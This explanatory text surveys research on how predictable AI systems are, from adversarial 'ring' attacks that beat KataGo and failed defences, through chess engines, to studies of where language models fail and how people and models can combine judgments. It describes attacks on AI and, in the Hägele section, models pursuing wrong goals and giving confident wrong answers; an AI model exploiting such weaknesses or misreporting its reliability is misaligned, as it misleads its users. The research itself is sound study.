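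The weakness was surprising because a program trained by self-play always faces an opponent that is trying to win, so it should come across any weakness that is easy to exploit. In an idealised form, self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Earlier research had also argued that in games like Go, circular results, as in rock-paper-scissors, become rarer as players improve. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness.

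### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The updated program soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developer's method after much more of this training. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a different kind of network. KataGo has a convolutional network, and its developer had suggested that such networks learn to judge a group's safety by looking at small areas of the board, which fails for large groups. So the researchers trained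 a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

None of the defences held when the researchers trained new adversaries against them:

| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
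| Nine rounds, against the last round's adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman with a search of 64 visits, so even the attack that works only at 512 visits beats a program stronger than any person. But the fall from 81% to 4% shows that the nine rounds of training, together with more search, stopped one kind of attack. The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players.

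Most of the new adversaries still used a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. To a person, these variations look much alike and are all easy to defend against. The trained networks could defend against the rings they had trained on but not against new variations. One adversary also used an unrelated trick that got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

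Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a more likely cause than the convolutional network. A program that learns by playing only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake, because the copies share its weaknesses. However, the researchers found that defending against any fixed strategy took little computing power, and they suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. In their experiments, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

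As with image classifiers, the weakness matters mainly when someone sets out to exploit it. An amateur who studies her games with KataGo will rarely meet one of these rings, but someone who bet on KataGo to beat every opponent would be taking a serious risk. KataGo's Elo rating doesn't reflect that risk, because it is based on past games, almost none of which were against an opponent who knew about the ring.

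### What Go players learned from programs

AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves have also helped human players. Lee Sedol said that they made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin and colleagues found signs that many professionals reconsidered their play in the same way.

Researchers studied professional Go games from 1950 to 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves. They used the Go program KataGo to compare a player's chance of winning after her actual move with her chance after the move the program rated best. On this measure, the quality of professional play barely changed over the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

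The researchers measured a game's novelty by how early its sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the records. Until 2016, this point came later and later, as one would expect when the records grow and there are more old games to match. After superhuman programs appeared, players started leaving known sequences earlier.

New moves also became nearly as good as other moves. Before these programs appeared, moves that departed from all earlier games scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, but afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower. Both kinds of move improved, ordinary ones by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

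Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain the whole improvement in professionals' play, and players seem to have learned something more general. Shin and colleagues found that even the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice had improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, which makes memorising the right answer practically impossible. Players also replied better after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

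One weakness of this measure is that the program scoring the moves is the same kind that the players were learning from. If players came to prefer moves that such programs rate highly, their scores would rise whether or not the moves were better. KataGo's mistakes about rings show that its ratings can be wrong, but it still evaluates ordinary positions, which make up nearly all of these games, far better than any human. Comparing the years before and after 2016 also can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, though the programs are the most likely cause because the rise was sudden and followed decades of little change.

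### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players mostly learned from programs by studying their moves. Schut and colleagues instead looked inside the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have, and then tried to teach those ideas to people. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing itself, without using any human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that this overlap can shrink in a network's deeper layers. In a different program of grandmaster strength, they could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers, but with only 50 to 65%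 from the deeper ones.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights *v*, one for each number in a given layer of the network. If *z* is the list of those numbers for a particular chess position, the weighted sum *v* · *z* scores how strongly the position shows the concept, as in a linear classifier.

To find the weights, they made use of AlphaZero's search, which compares many possible continuations from a position. They took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rated worse, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step *t*. Call these *z*⁺ for the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for a worse one. They then looked for the weights that

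minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step *t*.

The inequality requires the preferred continuation to show the concept at least as strongly as the worse one throughout. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy it, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising the total size of the weights makes most of them zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept.

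To choose which layers to search, they fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted how many independent directions the network's internal numbers varied in. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games produced more directions than the grandmasters' games, so those layers were the most likely to hold ideas missing from human chess.

The method produces many candidate concepts, and the researchers kept only those that were both teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed positions that illustrate it to another AI program that did not have the concept. The concept passed if this helped the program improve faster at such positions. A concept counted as novel if it contained information found in the directions of AlphaZero's games but not in those of the human games.

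In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened Black king. Most players would attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the Black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The researchers then gave four of the world's best grandmasters puzzles that called for the new concepts. The players studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried more puzzles. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its answers than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of chess. Schut and colleagues suspect that people approach a position with fixed expectations about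 which ideas apply, and that AlphaZero lacks these expectations because it learned without human games.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. According to the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase, so one more correct answer raised a score by six to eight percentage points. Chance or practice could account for part of the improvement. The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so players who improved on it might not win more games.

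Agreement with AlphaZero is what matters for predictability, though. The puzzles tested whether a person could name the move a stronger player would choose, and the grandmasters appear to have improved at this after seeing some examples. People may never predict such a program perfectly, but they can get better at it.

### A program trained to play like people

Grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because it did not play like them. But a player who wants a realistic practice opponent, or a coach who wants to predict a pupil's mistakes, needs a program that plays like a human.

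Chess websites have long offered weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead a strong program can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, show that this makes a program easier to beat but not more human-like. They compared versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, with people in real online games and found that the program chose the same move 33 to 41% of the time. The versions that searched furthest matched best, even for weak players. Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, did somewhat better, reaching 46% at its strongest. No version of either program matched players of one level much better than players of other levels.

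The researchers then built Maia, which has the same kind of network as Leela but learns to predict the next move in games between people, rather than to win games against itself. They trained nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, correctly predicting between about 51% and 53% of moves at its best. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes.

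Search makes a chess program much stronger, but it made Maia's predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. A program that looks ahead will often reject a natural-looking move because of a problem the human player never noticed.

A model with 53% accuracy still mispredicts nearly half of all moves. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. Others came from Maia's design. Better players should be more likely to find the right move, but *Maia-2* (2024) found that the chance of the correct move rose steadily from the weakest original version to the strongest in only 1% of a sample of positions. With the paper's single model for all levels, it rose steadily in 27%.

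### Engines that share a game with a weaker partner

People often cannot use a strong program's advice, because the recommended move works only if the next few moves are equally precise, and the player does not find them. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether a chess program could do better by taking its partner's limits into account.

Researchers set up two kinds of team game, with a strong and a weak program on each side. In one, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type. The weak partner was the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are better than only about a fifth of players on Lichess. The opposing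 team was Leela and another copy of the same Maia.

One of their engines, the expector, uses models of the other players. In the coin-toss game, it considers each combination of partners who might make the next two moves, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Another, the tree agent, is Maia with search added, so it explores the continuations that a player like its partner would probably choose. The third, the attuned agent, is a version of Leela trained further in these team games.

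All three beat Leela when they had a weak partner, although Leela is much stronger on its own. In the coin-toss game, the expector's team scored 66.5%, counting each draw as half a win. The expector scored 14% against Leela one-on-one in ordinary chess. The tree agent scored 60% in hand and brain but only 0.5% against Leela one-on-one.

The partners' moves explain this result. On average, each of the expector's moves in the coin-toss game lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for each of Leela's. But the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Leela left its partner in positions that only Leela could handle, whereas the expector accepted slightly worse positions in which its partner made smaller mistakes. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he does something similar when he plays hand and brain with a weaker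 player.

The successful engines played good chess and accounted for the mistakes the weaker players were likely to make. Being weak did not help by itself. When Maia played hand and brain without a strong partner, it scored only 40% against Leela's team.

These programs could also use their knowledge of human mistakes against people. Part of the expector's advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. It helped its partner and tricked its opponent because its goal was for its own team to win, so making a program understand human mistakes does not by itself make it helpful.

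The advantage depended on the partner's style as well as its strength. Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to about the same strength, and the engines designed to partner Maia then lost to Leela's team. When the partners were 23 versions of Maia, each imitating a particular person, the expector still did better than Leela, but its median score was only 53.3%. All the partners in these experiments were programs, and the expector used Maia to predict their moves. Maia predicts only about half of people's moves correctly, so an engine that relied on it would often mispredict a human partner's moves.

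## Where people expect language models to fail, and where they do fail

A chess program plays one game, so its past results show how strong it is. A language model will attempt almost any task that can be put into words, including many that nobody has tested it on. Users therefore have to guess what it can do from the answers they have already seen. These guesses can be wrong because skills that go together in people may not go together in a model. For example, a model that passes the bar exam may lack other skills that users would expect from a person who passed it.

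### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied people's guesses about whether a language model will answer correctly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Survey participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

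For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were consistent enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn the pattern. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change someone's estimate (46% compared with 32%). People doubt the model on hard questions after it gets an easy one wrong, but a right answer to an easy question has little effect on what they expect for hard ones.

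These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can mislead people about a language model. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out who was playing where in a football team after several players had swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a second, almost identically worded question, but it got that one wrong.

The harm from such a mistake depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a user believes the model will be right with probability *b*, it is worth using when *b* is greater than α(1 − *b*), which means when

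*b* > α / (1 + α)

If α is 1, she should use the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. If α is 99, she should use it only if she is at least 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues scored each belief about a model's answer as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model does well on this measure if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The larger α is, the more the doubt matters.

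The researchers compared eight models, rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. With a threshold of 99%, Alpaca had the highest score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379. GPT-4 could answer more questions, but its good answers made people too confident about the rest.

This reversal is small. GPT-4 was still ahead at a threshold of 90%, and the final gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of it. The study also used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing a single answer, whereas real users see many. It gives some evidence that a more capable model can be the worse choice, but weaker evidence that this happens often.

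### How the better model can be the worse choice

A hypothetical travel agency gets 300 questions a month, 100 of each of three kinds, and is choosing between two models.

| Kind of question | Model A answers correctly | Model B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flight times | 98 | 98 |
| Visa rules | 10 | 95 |
| Currency sums | 10 | 60 |

Model B is right 84% of the time and model A 39%, and A does not do better on any kind of question. Suppose a right answer saves the agency £1 of staff time and a wrong one costs it £10.

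The staff try model A, soon see that it gets visas and sums wrong, and use it only for flight times. It saves them £98 and costs them £20, so they gain £78. They then try model B, which handles complicated visa rules well. They assume that a model that can do that can also convert euros into dollars, so they use it for everything. It gives 253 right answers and 47 wrong ones, and they lose £217.

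If the staff had known about the sums, they would have used model B only for flights and visas and gained £123, more than model A could earn them. If a wrong answer cost only £1, model B would be the better choice even with their mistake, gaining them £206 compared with £96 for model A. Model B does harm here only because errors are expensive and the staff don't know where to expect them.

### Errors on questions people find easy

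The staff in this example expect a model that can do hard tasks to do easy ones too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, along with practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They rated the difficulty of each question from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how often an average person would get it wrong.

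Nearly all the models did worse on questions that people thought were harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But the models were not safe to use at any level of difficulty, with the main exception of science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the LLaMA models answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on the model before it mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

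Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to trust them, but they might still fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might get it right if the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

The newer models also gave less warning when they failed. Older models often responded to a question they could not answer with irrelevant text, which made the failure obvious. Models further trained to follow instructions usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models generally did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalising answers that hedged or seemed uncertain. If so, training meant to make the models more helpful also removed a warning sign that users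 could have relied on.

Users did not make up for this by checking more carefully. In a second survey, people who judged whether the models' answers were correct often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were hard. They caught enough errors only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

These results are dated, since the newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length before answering. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar failures by 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures still happened but not how often.

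### Consultants with and without GPT-4

Most people in these surveys were not experts in the subjects of the questions. Professionals might be better at spotting a model's mistakes in their own work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" in the title means that two tasks may look equally hard to a person even though a model can do only one of them.

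About half of the consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was good at it. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 tasks on average than those without it, and worked 25.1% faster. Graders gave their work an average of 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the others.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in interview notes changed the answer. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to using it well. The introduction may have made people trust GPT-4 too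 much, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 as clearer and more coherent than those of consultants without it, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued would therefore have been more likely to trust a wrong recommendation if the consultant had used GPT-4.

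The experiment included only one task that GPT-4 was bad at, and the researchers had looked for such a task. The result therefore shows that skilled people can fail to notice when a task is beyond a model, but not how much of a consultant's work consists of such tasks. The researchers used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well succeed at the task.

### Why probable text is easier for a language model

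If people's intuitions about difficulty are unreliable, it would help to know what makes a task hard for a language model. As McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, GPT-4 did better when the right answer was a probable sentence. They explain this with Bayes' rule, a theorem about probabilities. When a model looks for the most probable output to follow an input, it is in effect looking for the output that makes this product largest:

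P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model decodes a cipher, the first factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the sentence is in ordinary text. Only one sentence fits the message exactly, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, however common they are. But a model learns the first factor only approximately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives the correct but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but ordinary sentence a fit of 0.02. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common, its product is more than twice as large (0.02 × 100 = 2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9), and the model gives the wrong answer.

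McCoy and colleagues claim that a system that is good at predicting text will tend to behave as though it did this multiplication, not that it actually does it. This would also explain why the errors are so fluent. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a message about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced a fluent sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

How common the task is matters as well. There are 25 ways to shift the letters of the alphabet, and the same rule works for all of them. Writers mostly use three. A shift of one is the obvious example when explaining ciphers, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people on Internet forums use a shift of thirteen to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, but less than 3% with any other, even though the researchers told it which shift to use and gave it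 an example. The same thing happened with other pairs of tasks:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Similar but rarer task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of three | 76% | Decode a shift of two | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
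| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Sorting numbers provides a check on this explanation. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracy was similar for both, at 82% for ascending and 80% for descending.

GPT-4 could decode shifts of one and three but failed at a shift of two. People who thought of it as a person would have expected it to succeed, because a person who can decode the first two has understood the rule. The failure was less surprising given how the model was trained and how rarely people use a shift of two. GPT-4's different method therefore made it harder to predict for people who assumed it worked like a person, but not for those who considered its training.

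This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that models make more errors on questions people find harder. The two results are compatible if the questions people find hard are usually also rare, such as adding 100-digit numbers. People's intuitions would then mislead them mainly about simple but rare tasks.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an answer straight away, and they acknowledge that it does better when it works step by step. So they tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it still made more errors when the task or the answer was improbable. This is not surprising, since o1 was probably trained to predict text as well as to reason. The effect can appear only where a model still makes mistakes, so it will matter less as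 models get better at simple tasks like these. A newer model might still show it on rare tasks that are hard enough to cause errors.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

By reasoning from a model's training, a user can tell which of two tasks is likely to be harder for it, but not whether it will get a particular question right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a method for predicting success on individual questions. The method rates how much each question demands of various abilities, then uses a model's past answers to estimate its level of each ability.

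*Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, describes the 18 scales used for the ratings, each with written criteria. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, as well as knowledge of fields such as natural science. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale.

For example, a model might usually succeed on questions that demand up to level 4 of knowledge but only up to level 2 of quantitative reasoning. Its average exam score would hide this difference. A hospital that knew both levels could predict, even for questions the model has never been asked, that it is likely to know what a drug does but may get a dose calculation wrong.

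The researchers make the predictions by training a second program, called an assessor, on the demand ratings. They add a rating for how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. They report that the assessor predicts success well, both on new questions of familiar kinds and on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

This would help with the problem Vafa and colleagues describe, because users would no longer have to rely on intuition about which skills go together. The ratings also don't depend on how well any particular group of people or models performs, so they should not go out of date when models improve. But they are only as good as GPT-4o's judgment of what a question demands, and they must include whatever makes a task hard for a language model. The 16 scales listed in *Scales++* do not include how common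 a task is in written text, so those scales alone would give a shift of two and a shift of three almost the same ratings, although GPT-4's accuracy was 2% on the first and 76% on the second.

### Systematic and random errors

Even an accurate assessor can give only a probability if a model answers the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is of this kind in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They tested more recent models, all from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. For most tests they collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

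error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, so it measures systematic error. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence:

incoherence = variance / error

The measure is the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means nearly all its errors are inconsistent.

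Suppose two models repeatedly write a computer program that must pass the same ten tests. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. The first model always passes the same five tests and fails the other five. Its error is 0.5, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model passes each test on half of its attempts. Its average score on every test is 0.5, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.25. Variance makes up half of the error, so the incoherence is 0.5. Both models fail half the time, but only the first model's user can learn which tests it will fail.

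Low incoherence doesn't mean a model is good at the task. If the second model improved until it passed each test nine times out of ten, its error would fall to 0.1, but its incoherence would rise to 0.9, because 0.09 of that error would be variance and only 0.01 would be bias.

Hägele and colleagues measured this on difficult science questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Even among attempts at a single question, those that were longer than usual had more incoherent errors, so the pattern isn't only due to models reasoning for longer about harder questions. These longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. A user who notices that a model is taking unusually long therefore has some reason to expect a different answer if she asks again, but little reason to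 think the first answer is wrong.

By contrast, deliberately giving the models more room to reason made them more accurate and, except for Sonnet 4, slightly less incoherent. The researchers suggest that the extra room lets a model correct its own mistakes, but the companies have not published how these settings work.

Making a model larger did not reliably make its errors more consistent. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than the smaller ones. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the test spent on them, not by how hard people thought they were. Because "easy" has a different meaning in Zhou and colleagues' study, the two sets of results on easy questions aren't directly comparable, even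 if Hägele and colleagues' may sound more encouraging.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, systematic error fell faster than random error, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Random errors are easier to deal with in one respect, because asking again can reveal them. If a model gives three different answers to the same question, at least two are wrong, whereas a model with a systematic error will repeat it. Averaging also reduces random error. With o4-mini, averaging *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. But this works only if a user can get several answers before any of them takes effect, and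 an agent usually can't undo deleting a file or sending a payment.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when very capable models fail at long, complicated tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are better evidence about accidents than about the pursuit of wrong goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has high bias, but it may have learned a false fact, and the error doesn't suggest a goal. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training had not rewarded anything much different from what people wanted. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would do the wrong thing more consistently.

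## Combining human and machine judgments that err differently

A language model will repeat a systematic error, but a second judge that doesn't make the same mistake may reveal it. People and machines often fail on different items, so together they may do better than either does alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is one way a machine's differences from people can be an advantage.

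### What two judges can gain from each other

Suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 skin lesions are cancerous, and each gets 80 right. What they can gain by working together depends on how much their errors overlap:

| | Same 20 errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
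| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Total right if someone always picks the right judge | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Total right if someone picks the right judge in three-quarters of disagreements | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Total right if a coin toss settles disagreements | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If both judges make the same errors, the second adds nothing. If their errors differ, combining their judgments can raise the score, but only if someone can tell which judge to believe when they disagree. Choosing by coin toss leaves the score at 80. Picking the right judge in only a quarter of disagreements lowers it to 72 or 70, which is worse than either judge alone.

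Let *P* be the share of items that only the person gets right, and *M* the share that only the model gets right. Picking whichever judge is right on each item would add *P* to the model's accuracy and *M* to the person's, so the gain over the better judge is the smaller of *P* and *M*. A person who is right only where the model is also right adds nothing to the model's accuracy, however differently she thinks.

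### Pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models

Physicians and language models seem to err differently enough for combining their judgments to work in medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 2,133 written cases, each describing a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians had already diagnosed these cases on an online platform, where they could enter one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

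The researchers first translated every diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same answer. A diagnosis then received *w*/*r* points from each list it appeared on, where *r* is its position on the list and *w* is the weight given to whoever wrote the list. The pooled list ranked the diagnoses by their total points.

For example, suppose a physician lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. One model lists heart failure and then a clot, and another lists pneumonia and then a clot. With equal weights, the clot gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1½ and heart failure gets 1. The clot comes first on the pooled list, although only the physician ranked it first.

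The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the pooled lists on the rest. A member of a group gained weight by being right, and gained more when the others were wrong. In a group of five, a member gained 0.8 for being the only one to get a case right, and nothing if everyone got it right. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

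A single physician left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, compared with 34% to 54% for individual models and 22% for pooled lists from five physicians. Some of the difference between physicians and models may be due to physicians entering fewer diagnoses. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, and even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

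Physicians improved the models' results because the two made different errors. When the best model left out the correct diagnosis, a single physician listed it about 30% of the time, and both missed it in only about 24% of all cases. The models agreed with one another more often than with physicians, and this difference was especially large when both answers were wrong.

Nobody had to decide whom to trust in each case, because the wrong answers were spread over many of the more than 83,000 disorders in the medical vocabulary, while the right answers were all the same. Pooling is harder with yes-or-no questions, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

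Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the common, straightforward ones that physicians mostly see. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and a much more accurate model would leave fewer errors for physicians to correct.

### Independent judgments and advice

The physicians in that study made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. In practice, a hospital is more likely to give a physician the model's answer as advice and let her decide. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points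 higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with a procedure that keeps the judgments separate. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and online reviews.

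The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Its advantage came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own view accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person, judging independently, reached the AI's answer 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the procedure did worse than advice. People who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person gave the correct answer only 47% of the time. This low accuracy suggests that many items that fool an AI are also hard for people. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. With a less accurate AI, advice could work better.

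The comparison also slightly favours the procedure, because it uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases while advice uses only one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgments separate. The procedure also needs people who are good at the task. Advice did better in three comparisons where the AI explained its advice, and all three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task that people working alone got right only 51.1% of the time.

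### Judging whether AI systems are honest and safe

People also judge the answers and actions of AI systems, to train the systems and to catch harmful behaviour. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models could do this better together. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included questions about whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI system had deceived someone, and whether a statement about a culture was true. 416 paid online raters gave 35,613 judgments, and the researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

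People were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. Choosing whichever was right on each item would therefore give 78.0% accuracy, well above either alone. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been about 87%, so people and the model shared many errors but far from all.

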